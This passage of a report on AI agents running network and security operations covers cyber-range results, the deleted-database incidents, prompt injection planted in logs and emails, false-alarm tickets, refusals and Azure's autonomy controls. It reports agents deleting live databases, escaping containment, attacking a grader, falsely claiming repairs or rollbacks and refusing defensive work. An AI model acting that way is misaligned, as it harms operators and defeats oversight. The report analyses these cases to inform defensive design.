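A harder test followed on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

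AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a setup error gave them more access than AISI intended. The network's machines ran automatic protection software, but nobody acted on the alerts. Haigh therefore says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 15 hours can't be compared directly with CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time, because CrowdStrike measures how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine, while AISI measures the time to control a whole section of the network. A security team that noticed the model's early moves might have had hours to respond. The price matters more than the speed, because at $168 a run, one attacker could afford to try hundreds of organisations at once, and each would need somebody ready to respond.

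Booz Allen, an American government contractor, tested AI models against a defended network. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. But Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, and the article's title indicates that the ranking no longer held once some was added.

Attackers were already using agents on this scale before those tests. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the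 Chinese state and says that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and people still made the main decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. These figures all come from Anthropic, which had the records and also sells the model.

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although the government has published no forensic findings.

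Safeguards on commercial models may hold some attackers back, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best commercial ones, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

### When to act without waiting for a person

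A fast attack doesn't justify shutting down everything that looks odd. Suppose a system has flagged a machine, and $p$ is the probability that the attack is real. If the system contains the machine at once and the alert was false, the organisation loses $C$, the cost of a wrongful containment. If the system waits for a person and the attack is real, the organisation loses $L$, the extra damage that the attacker does in the meantime. The expected costs are

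$$\text{act at once: } (1-p)\,C \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } p\,L$$

The cost of containing a real attack doesn't appear because the organisation pays it either way, sooner or later. Acting at once is cheaper when $pL > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

With invented figures, suppose isolating the clerk's laptop by mistake wastes $200 of her time, and waiting during a real attack costs $50,000. The system should then isolate the laptop if the probability of an attack is above $200 / 50{,}200$, or about 0.4%. For a payment system, a wrongful shutdown might cost $500,000 and a delay during an attack $2 million, which would raise the threshold to 20%.

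A narrower action is justified at a lower probability of attack. Suppose the organisation could disable one suspicious administrator account on the payment system, which would cost $20,000 if the alert were false and prevent half of the $2 million loss if it were real. The system should disable the account when the probability of a real attack is above $20{,}000 / 1{,}020{,}000$, or about 2%. If an alert had a 10% chance of being real, the system could disable the account at once and let a person decide whether to shut everything down.

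The rule assumes that the person eventually decides correctly, and $L$ depends heavily on how long that takes. Suppose that an intruder who hasn't yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute, and that the average time to spread is CrowdStrike's 29 minutes. The probability that the attack has spread after $t$ minutes is then

$$1 - e^{-t/29}$$

This gives about 3% after one minute, 29% after ten and 87% after an hour. If most of the damage comes from spreading, a team that responds in ten minutes has about a third as much to gain from automatic containment as one that takes an hour. Automatic containment is therefore most valuable at night and in small organisations, but in both cases the fewest people are available to notice when it goes wrong.

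### Why the numbers are hard to get

An agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of $p$. AIDA's first agent classified the seven harmless mailbox logins as an attack with 95% confidence. A better estimate is the share of past alerts of the same kind that turned out to be real, but a new kind of attack has no past alerts.

$L$ is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the attacker would have done next. Most delays cost nothing but a few cost millions, so an average from one company's records may depend on two or three incidents.

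Counting alerts separately can also inflate $L$. On the hypothetical day with 1,000 alerts, the Amazon Web Services agent escalated about 270, of which about 4% were real. That 4% is ten times the threshold for isolating a laptop. If each alert concerned a different laptop, the rule would isolate all 270. About 260 of those isolations would be wrong, and they would cost $52,000 a day.

The rule recommends this because it counts a $50,000 loss for every real alert. But suppose one attack typically sets off 50 alerts and the company could stop it at any of them. Waiting on one alert then costs only about $1,000, which raises the threshold to $200/1{,}200$, or about 17%. The company should therefore isolate none of the 270 laptops on this evidence alone. An organisation needs to group alerts by attack before it applies the rule, and the automated groupings can be wrong.

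An attacker can also exploit the rule. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock that colleague out. Automatic containment has the same weakness on a larger scale. A criminal could take a payment system offline without breaking into it, by faking an attack convincing enough to make the defender shut it down. The organisation's past data would still suggest a high $p$, because nobody was faking attacks when it collected the data.

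Capping how many machines the system may isolate in an hour would limit the damage from a provoked shutdown, as would requiring a second, independent kind of evidence before the system acts on anything critical. But both measures also help a real attacker, who can infect more machines than the cap allows the system to isolate, or leave only one kind of trace. An organisation has to decide whether a provoked shutdown or an uncontained attack would do more harm, and the answer may differ between its laptops and its payment system.

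### What automatic defence has done so far

Commercial products already contain attacks automatically. Microsoft's Defender can cut off a machine and disable an account when several signals point to an attack in progress. Customers can exempt particular machines, and staff can reverse an action. Few independent figures seem to exist on how often such products act wrongly, or on how many attacks they stop that a person would have missed.

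On AISI's hardened network, the automatic protection software did not stop either Astra model in any completed run. It might have been much more useful with a security team to follow up its warnings.

Researchers have mostly studied autonomous defence in simulations. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses one called CAGE 4, in which several agents defend different parts of a network. The agents can remove an intruder's software, restore a machine or block traffic between zones. They lose points when the intruder makes progress and when ordinary users can't work, so an agent can't score well by disconnecting everything.

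Most earlier defenders in such simulations used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. Castro and colleagues note that this training is expensive and that what the program learns may not carry over to another network. A language model needs no training on the specific network and can give reasons for its actions. The researchers tested teams that combined the two kinds of agent and found strengths and weaknesses in both.

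Vendors make bolder claims. *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), a press release from Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software, says that attackers' success fell "from 100% to 0% under active AI defense". Disconnecting every machine would also reduce attackers' success to 0%, so the figure means little without a measure of how well ordinary users could keep working.

Another vendor, Simbian, published a benchmark that used real security records and had less favorable results. SecurityBrief reports that current frontier models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Simbian and Alias Robotics tested different things, so both results could be right. A model that reacts well to one attack in a prepared network may still struggle to find traces of an attack among many ordinary records.

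### Finding and patching flaws

Automation has stronger results in patching, partly because a test can show whether a patch works. Seven teams competed in the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Their systems combined language models with older methods of analysing programs. During the contest, the systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted, then wrote patches, all without human help.

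According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

Forty-five minutes compares well with the NCSC's advice to fix flaws within hours. But the systems could read and change the source code, which most companies can't do with the software they buy. A company with a flaw in its firewall has to wait for the supplier's patch, test it and find a time to restart the firewall. Agents could speed up the testing and installation, but that would carry the same risks as any other network change.

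Flaws in a company's own settings are easier to fix, because the company doesn't need a supplier to fix them. Over two weeks, AISI used several frontier models to look for such flaws in a test copy of its research platform. Its staff found and fixed several, including one in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A company can do this work before an attack, without having to make decisions within 29 minutes.

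### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Security software that can isolate a laptop in seconds can also disable millions of machines by mistake. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where it can see and block almost anything. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files led Falcon to look for a 21st item of data when it had only 20. Falcon read memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

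A flaw in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the faulty file through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so they couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, often after looking up a separate recovery key for each encrypted disk. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

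The outage gives an idea of how large $C$ can become when one mistake reaches every machine at once, although it involved no AI agent and no false alarm about an attack. The $200 for isolating a laptop assumes that the clerk's colleagues can cover for her and that the help desk has time to reconnect her. Neither would be true if a faulty agent isolated every laptop in the company in the same minute.

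CrowdStrike had tested new versions of the Falcon program in stages but sent these files to all customers together, because protection against a new attack is urgent. It has since begun sending the files out in stages too. If the July update had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. However, staging makes the other 99% wait longer for protection.

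An organisation could limit an agent in a similar way by letting it isolate a few machines immediately but requiring a person's approval to isolate more. In a ransomware outbreak, that approval would have to come within minutes.

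## Mistakes, deception and loss of service when AI agents hold administrator rights

Like CrowdStrike's Falcon, an AI agent that repairs networks needs enough access to do serious damage. It may have to delete the damaged copy of a corrupted database before restoring it, or disable accounts to stop an intruder. The administrator rights that allow this would also let it delete a healthy database.

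Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions that the agent's account permits, and $h(a)$ the harm that action $a$ would do if the agent took it by mistake. The most that one mistake can cost is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} h(a)$$

A better model makes harmful choices less often, but this maximum stays the same until somebody removes permissions from $\mathcal{A}$. Small risks also add up. If one action in 100,000 destroyed something important, an agent that took 10,000 actions a year would have nearly a 10% chance of doing so within the year. (Both numbers are invented.)

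An organisation that gives an agent administrator rights therefore has to ask how often the agent will go beyond its instructions, and whether an outsider could trick it into doing so. It also has to plan for the model being unavailable, and for a mistake that affects many of the model's users at the same time.

### Guessing what an instruction means

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to silence "that noisy alert" on a test server. If three alerts are noisy, the agent has to work out which one the engineer means. It might also switch off the alert for every server, which would stop the noise but hide a real fault on another server.

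*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make such mistakes. It used 69 routine tasks, such as rolling back a test release or deleting old branches of code, each based on a real incident, a known software flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each task had 32 wordings, making 2,208 prompts in total. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or live system. The correct action for each task was the same in every wording. The agents could act without approval, and the test software compared the system before and after each run.

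| Software and model | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target or too broad an action | Asked a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |

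The abstract says that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but this range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. For Claude Code, for example, the calculation is

$$\frac{27.0}{21.4 + 27.0} \approx 55.8\%$$

As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The higher figures are still useful to an operator because they mean that when these agents acted on such instructions, they overstepped more than half the time.

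Most of the errors came from vague descriptions of the target. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% ended with the correct action and nothing more when the instruction named the exact target, compared with only 8.6% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". In those cases, the agents usually chose a plausible target and acted on it.

The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would reach a shared or live system, where a careful administrator would ask more questions.

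Agents were also much more likely to go too far when a task involved controls that many services share. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4–37.6% for other kinds of work. This is a concern for network administration because a routing or firewall setting usually affects more than one service.

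These rates would be lower in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues made most of the instructions vague on purpose, tested small models and simulated the heavier tools. They recognised only one correct action per task, so a defensible alternative may have counted as a violation. Some of the problem is also easy to fix. An engineer can name the exact server, and a company can choose software that makes it easy for the agent to ask questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question three times as often in Codex, its maker's own software, as in OpenCode.

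Stronger models also make forbidden changes. In Incident-Arena, the repair test with the newest models, Fu and colleagues found such changes in 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts. Of the 439 with detailed records, 261 involved changes to a part of the system that was not at fault, and 51 involved changes to protected settings on the database server. The checks were hidden and the instructions were brief, so the agents may not always have been able to identify which changes were forbidden.

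Forbidden changes were the main reason for about 9% of GPT-6 Astra's failures but 31% of Grok 4.7's.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article from @IT on accidents with agents, reports that Lemkin had told it 11 times not to change anything. Evidently nothing outside the conversation enforced the freeze.

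The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. When he questioned it, the agent said it had panicked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. All of these measures limit the damage without relying on the model to follow instructions better.

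Fu and colleagues tested how far an agent's account of a repair can be trusted. They had a separate program reintroduce a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after testing the database once while it was briefly working. Operators therefore need to check repairs independently of the agent's report.

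A worse deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs car rental businesses. A coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the system. The outage lasted 30 hours.

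TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent got into the live system through an access token with broad permissions. The cloud provider kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data and let one command delete both without confirmation, so a tired engineer with the same token could have made the same mistake.

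### The disputed outage at Amazon

People often disagree about whether to blame the agent or its permissions. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that AWS engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours in December 2025. The newspaper also reported that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

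Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected one service, used to track cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems. It calls the newspaper's report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

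The two accounts of the December outage are mostly consistent. In its statements, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper also reports that permissions were too broad. Amazon and the newspaper disagree about what to call the cause. As GeekWire points out, Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells such tools.

Amazon is right that the same permissions would have let a person make the same mistake, but a person fixing a small problem would probably have been less likely to delete the whole environment. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. A proper comparison would require counting how many changes people and agents each make.

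Similar arguments about whether AI was to blame have followed other failures. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, and internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI help, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the cause. In Sweden, a newspaper's sources said an agent had deleted a finished television season, but the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

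The best count of such cases is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, a company that sells data security software. It lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The study reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report. It found actual damage in 137 of the 344, including 65 cases of deleted data. In nearly all of them, the agent could use a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before a dangerous command.

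These counts show that the accidents happen but not how often, because companies don't disclose many of them and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The AI developers OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. OpenAI's case was more serious because its agents worked around restrictions meant to contain them. About 700 of the agents took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

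OpenAI attributes the breach to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued their assigned goal in ways nobody intended. It has admitted that it could have responded earlier to warning signs in the preceding weeks. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that may have been affected by its models.

The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

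Many of these agents were working on cybersecurity tests, which reward finding a way past a barrier. An agent that updates routers has a different job, so the incidents don't show how often it would do anything similar. But they weaken the hope that agents will stop overstepping as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's low rate of forbidden changes in Incident-Arena is encouraging, but OpenAI held back the model meant to succeed it because of this problem.

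Ordinary repair work can also end in a break-in. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that graded its work instead of finishing the task. Fu and colleagues blame their own design, which left out information the agent needed to submit an answer. A company's instructions to its agents will sometimes have similar gaps.

### Instructions hidden in logs, tickets and emails

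An agent with well-chosen permissions and clear instructions can still do harm if an outsider gives it different instructions. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the contents of a log file and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and has to infer which instructions to follow. Suppliers train models to ignore instructions from the wrong source, which makes these attacks less likely to succeed but does not prevent all of them.

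Network and security work exposes agents to many such texts. Logs record names and addresses that outsiders type, even when they fail to log in. Anyone who can reach the help desk can write a ticket. A security agent's job includes reading suspicious emails. Through these texts, an attacker with no account on the company's network can try to make use of the agent's rights. Computer scientists call a program tricked into misusing its rights a confused deputy.

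A read-only agent that obeyed instructions planted by an attacker might close an alert about a real attack. If the agent could also change firewalls and accounts, planted instructions could make it open the network to the attacker.

@IT cites a report by the security company Kaspersky in which an agent called OpenClaw read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key, a secret code that proves a user's identity, to an outsider. The case is weak evidence of how often the same trick would work against a security operations centre, whose agents may have stronger filters and narrower permissions. The claim that an intruder could take over a company's network by planting a log entry is an inference from how the models work and from cases like this one.

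Phishing works because people fall for false instructions too, but a suspicious employee can phone the supposed sender, and a trick that fools one employee may not fool another. Every copy of an agent uses the same model, so an attacker who finds wording that works can use it repeatedly. The most reliable protection is to prevent any agent that reads outsiders' text from making dangerous changes by itself.

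### Tickets about faults that don't exist

People also mislead agents by mistake. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tickets about eight emulated networks. Eighty tickets correctly described a real fault. Another 48 reported a real fault but blamed the wrong device or gave the wrong cause. The other 72 reported a fault on a healthy network, where the right answer was that nothing was wrong.

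When the fault was real, wrong details in the ticket hardly affected the agents' diagnoses. The average score for a correct and well-explained diagnosis was 0.93 out of 1 with an accurate ticket, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. The fault left evidence in the network, and the agents relied on that evidence more than on the ticket.

On healthy networks, the average score dropped to 0.82. The agents usually established that the reported symptom wasn't there, but they then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity and reported that as the cause.

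The researchers also rewrote the 72 false tickets in several styles. One set removed addresses and device names and expressed doubt about the cause.

| Agent and model | Reported a fault, standard ticket | Reported a fault, vague ticket | Gave no answer, vague ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SADE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 34% | 8% |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 16% | 45% | 8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74% | 49% |

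The "reported a fault" columns count only runs in which the agent gave an answer. Claude Code was the most accurate of the three agents with a standard ticket and by far the least accurate with a vague one. SADE, which has extra troubleshooting guides, made more false reports than Claude Code on standard tickets, perhaps because the guides gave it more things to find.

False tickets misled agents less often when the user sounded confident than when the user sounded hesitant. When a non-technical user insisted on a specific wrong cause, agents reported a fault in 16% of answered runs. The share rose to 35% when the user only suggested that cause, and to 47% when the ticket had no addresses or device names. A vague complaint such as "the internet keeps hiccuping" contains no definite claim that an agent can check and reject.

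These agents only had to diagnose the problem, so any claim about what they would have done with permission to make repairs is an inference. But an agent that has blamed a healthy device has a reason to change it. If a fifth of the 54 tickets that CENIC's engineers opened on an average day had been false alarms, an agent would have reported a nonexistent fault about twice a day, at the 17% average for standard tickets.

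Tseng and colleagues wrote the tickets themselves, and none was malicious, so the results don't measure prompt injection. An attacker could still exploit the same weakness by sending vague complaints to tie up an agent. Runs that ended without an answer were 9% of the total but accounted for 23% of the cost. A help desk could reduce the problem by using a form with fields for the device, the address and the time of the fault, and by telling the agent that "no fault found" is an acceptable answer.

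### Losing access to the model

An organisation that relies on an outside model can also lose access to it suddenly. Claude Fable 5 was out of service for about 18 days in 2026. A network operations centre as busy as CENIC's would have opened about 970 tickets in that time. Engineers still on staff could have handled those tickets more slowly, but a firm that had let its engineers go would have had a serious problem.

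OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to plan for a loss of service. After an agent got past a network restriction during training, the company announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The wording could cover customers' agents, though press reports described a pause in training. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards.

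It is unclear whether the pause has formally ended. By 1 December, AISI had published results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, using tools, which suggests that at least some of this work had resumed. A customer who needs an agent on duty every night would want a contract that states what happens during a pause.

A model can also be available but refuse the work. Suppliers add safeguards to stop criminals from using their models, and these can block defensive work because it involves the same malicious files and commands as an attack. GPT-5's refusals in the training investigations are one example. Refusals also interrupted some repairs in Incident-Arena, even though the repairs had nothing to do with security. Fu and colleagues retried up to three times before counting the attempt as a failure, and the retries usually worked.

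Models refused more often when the researchers asked them to read the 3,000 records of repair attempts and judge whether the agents had cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 696 (23%), Claude Opus 5 declined 138, GPT-6 Astra declined 11 and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined none. The question about cheating may have made the records look more suspicious than ordinary logs would. Still, a company that used Opus 5.5 to check its other agents could find that it refused to read nearly a quarter of their work.

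Refusals would probably be most frequent during a real attack, when the evidence is full of an intruder's commands and a delay would do the most harm. This is an inference, since none of these tests compared refusal rates in quiet and busy periods.

Many companies already depend on an outside cloud provider or managed security service, and they prepare for its failure with contracts and backups. They could similarly keep a second AI model ready, though the two models might not be reliable on the same incidents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar overall pass rates in Incident-Arena, but on one task Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15 attempts and Astra none, while on another Astra passed 14 and Opus 5.5 four. An operator who had used Astra's record to decide which incidents to hand over would need a different list for Opus 5.5.

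An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines would remain available whatever its supplier did, but it would perform less well. GLM-5.3, one of the better open-weight models, had about half of Astra's pass rate. Such a model could keep routine work going while people handled the rest.

### The same mistake in many organisations

If thousands of organisations use the same model, an error in it could affect all of them within hours. Accidents would then come in clusters, even if the average number stayed the same.

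Suppose $N$ organisations each have a probability $p$ of a serious outage caused by an agent in a given month, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outages of any two organisations. The expected number of outages is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

With 1,000 organisations and a 1% risk each, the expected number is 10 a month. If the outages are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so a month with 50 outages is practically impossible. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, and such a month could happen every year or two. Customers would then all need the same specialists and the same supplier's help at once. (These figures are invented too, and nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for AI agents that run networks.)

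Incident-Arena offers some evidence that related models fail together. In one task, two faults had stopped a workplace chat service from sending messages. The four OpenAI models failed all 60 of their attempts, while Anthropic's three models passed 14 of 45. On another task involving the same service, OpenAI's models passed 90% of attempts and Anthropic's passed about 20%.

This could be due to a weakness the models share or to the software around them, because each supplier's models ran in that supplier's own coding tool. Models from different suppliers also made some of the same errors. On the hardest task, nine of the ten models failed every attempt, and the tenth, GPT-6 Sol, passed two of its 15 attempts.

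Agents that fail the same test will not necessarily fail on the same day. Companies have different networks, instructions and permissions, so a weakness in the model might cause trouble at one firm months before another. A simultaneous failure would need a common trigger, such as a model update, an unusual fault in a widely used product, or a planted text that an attacker sent to all of them. CrowdStrike's update shows that a common trigger can disable millions of machines. No comparable case involving AI agents has occurred yet, so the prediction that one will is an inference.

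Using a different supplier's model to check an agent's work would help if the two models make different mistakes, as they often did in Incident-Arena. The risk across a whole industry is harder to reduce. Picking the model with the best test results is sensible for a single company, but if its competitors do the same, they will all depend on one supplier.

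## Technical limits on what an agent may do

An organisation can limit what an agent can do, even though it can't correct the mistakes in the supplier's model that the agent uses. Ordinary software can check each action beforehand, test the result and undo the action if the test fails. The system Malik described in June 2026, which repairs network faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud, uses all of these controls.

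### One repair from alarm to rollback

Suppose four parallel links, each 40% full, connect two parts of a data centre, and one starts corrupting traffic. The intake agent classifies the incident, adds the link's history and a map of the surrounding network, and decides whether the system is allowed to handle this kind of fault. The planning agent attributes the corruption to a failing optical part and proposes moving the traffic to the other three links and shutting the faulty one. Under its plan, the repair has succeeded when no more traffic is corrupted, and the system gives up if any remaining link is more than 70% full.

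The system then checks whether the agent has permission to act. Malik sorts actions into four risk classes: read-only, low-risk change, high-risk change and destructive. Each agent has its own identity and may act only on certain devices, such as those in one data centre. The system also limits how often an agent acts and how many devices it affects at once. Every plan is checked against fixed rules before the agent carries it out, so a persuasive explanation does not help a bad plan pass.

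The system next estimates the blast radius by working out which services and customers would suffer if the shutdown went wrong, whether the remaining equipment could carry the load, and whether other work in progress would make matters worse. Here the three remaining links would each be about 53% full. If engineers had already taken one of them down for maintenance, the other two would each be 80% full, and the system would block the repair and call a person.

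If the repair passes, the execution agent locks the router so that no other program can change it, saves the configuration and shuts the link. The verification agent tests whether the corruption has stopped and continues monitoring for a set period. If the test fails or the other links fill up, the system restores the saved configuration without human approval.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the map. If the map omits a customer whose backup line uses the faulty link, the system will miss the harm to that customer. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security response, adds a trial run of each containment action in a digital twin. The trial run could reveal, for example, that a machine the agent is about to isolate is the company's only working DNS server. But a twin built from the same faulty records would have the same gap.

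For critical decisions, Malik also requires several separate model calls to agree. This should catch random errors, but it helps less when the model misreads the evidence the same way every time. A majority vote didn't help in ALERT-BENCH.

### How an agent gains and loses authority

Malik calls his approach progressive autonomy. An agent starts with little authority and gains more as its record improves.

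| Level | Name | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Advisory | Suggest actions for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Supervised | Act once a person has approved |
| 2 | Monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | Act without any human involvement on approved kinds of incident |
| 4 | Self-improving | Change its own procedures in the light of results |

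These levels are unrelated to TM Forum's, despite the similar numbering. An agent can have different levels for different work, such as Level 3 for failed links and Level 1 for firewalls.

Promotion depends on five measures: the share of incidents the agent resolves correctly without help, the average time to a verified repair, the share of its actions that were unnecessary or wrong, how often the system rolls back its work, and how often people override it. The agent has to meet the threshold on every measure for a minimum period. Malik doesn't say what the thresholds are or how long the period is.

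Some of these measures become less informative as the agent moves up the levels. Overrides reveal errors only if reviewers notice them, and at Level 3 nobody reviews individual repairs. The success rate then depends on the system's own tests. In Incident-Arena, agents facing a database fault that kept returning declared it resolved in 11 of 17 runs, so an organisation should keep people checking a sample of repairs at Level 3. At Level 4 the agent's record goes out of date, because an agent that rewrites its procedures no longer works as it did when it was promoted.

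If too many repairs of one kind fail within a set time, a circuit breaker automatically lowers the agent's level of autonomy for that kind of incident. If failures rise across all kinds, a global breaker can return the whole system to only giving advice. Repeated human overrides prompt a review.

A circuit breaker can react only to failures that the system has detected. If an agent starts $r$ repairs a minute and each takes $\tau$ minutes to test, it will have started about $r\tau$ repairs before the first result arrives. At two repairs a minute and 15 minutes of testing, that is 30 devices. If the repair itself is harmful, all 30 may be out of service before the breaker trips. A limit of five devices under repair at once would cap the damage at five devices, however slowly the breaker reacted.

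### The results at Azure

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures by itself, in minutes instead of hours. It makes a needless repair in under 5% of cases, and he says none of these caused harm that customers could see.

This is one employee's account of his employer's system. The June paper gives no incident counts and comes with no published dataset, and nobody outside Microsoft appears to have checked the results. Without incident counts, a needless-repair rate of "under 5%" could mean a handful of mistakes a year or, if the system made 1,000 repairs a day, nearly 50 a day.

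A companion paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), describes a network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without help, and the average repair time for those incidents fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes. The system covered 12 categories of incident at first and 47 after six months. No autonomous action caused an incident in the two most serious grades.

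The success rate covers only incidents that "qualified", and the intake agent decides which ones do, so a cautious agent could achieve a high rate by accepting only easy ones. The agents would resolve about 19% of all incidents if a fifth qualified and about 77% if four fifths did, but Malik doesn't say what share qualified. The repair times are also hard to interpret, because the faults that agents resolve alone may always have been quicker to fix than average.

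Microsoft reports much smaller gains for fibre faults in Azure's long-distance network, where it says its NetAI agents help it detect problems 60% sooner and improve repair times by 25%. This doesn't contradict Malik, since someone still has to go out and mend a broken cable, but it shows how much the gain depends on the kind of fault.

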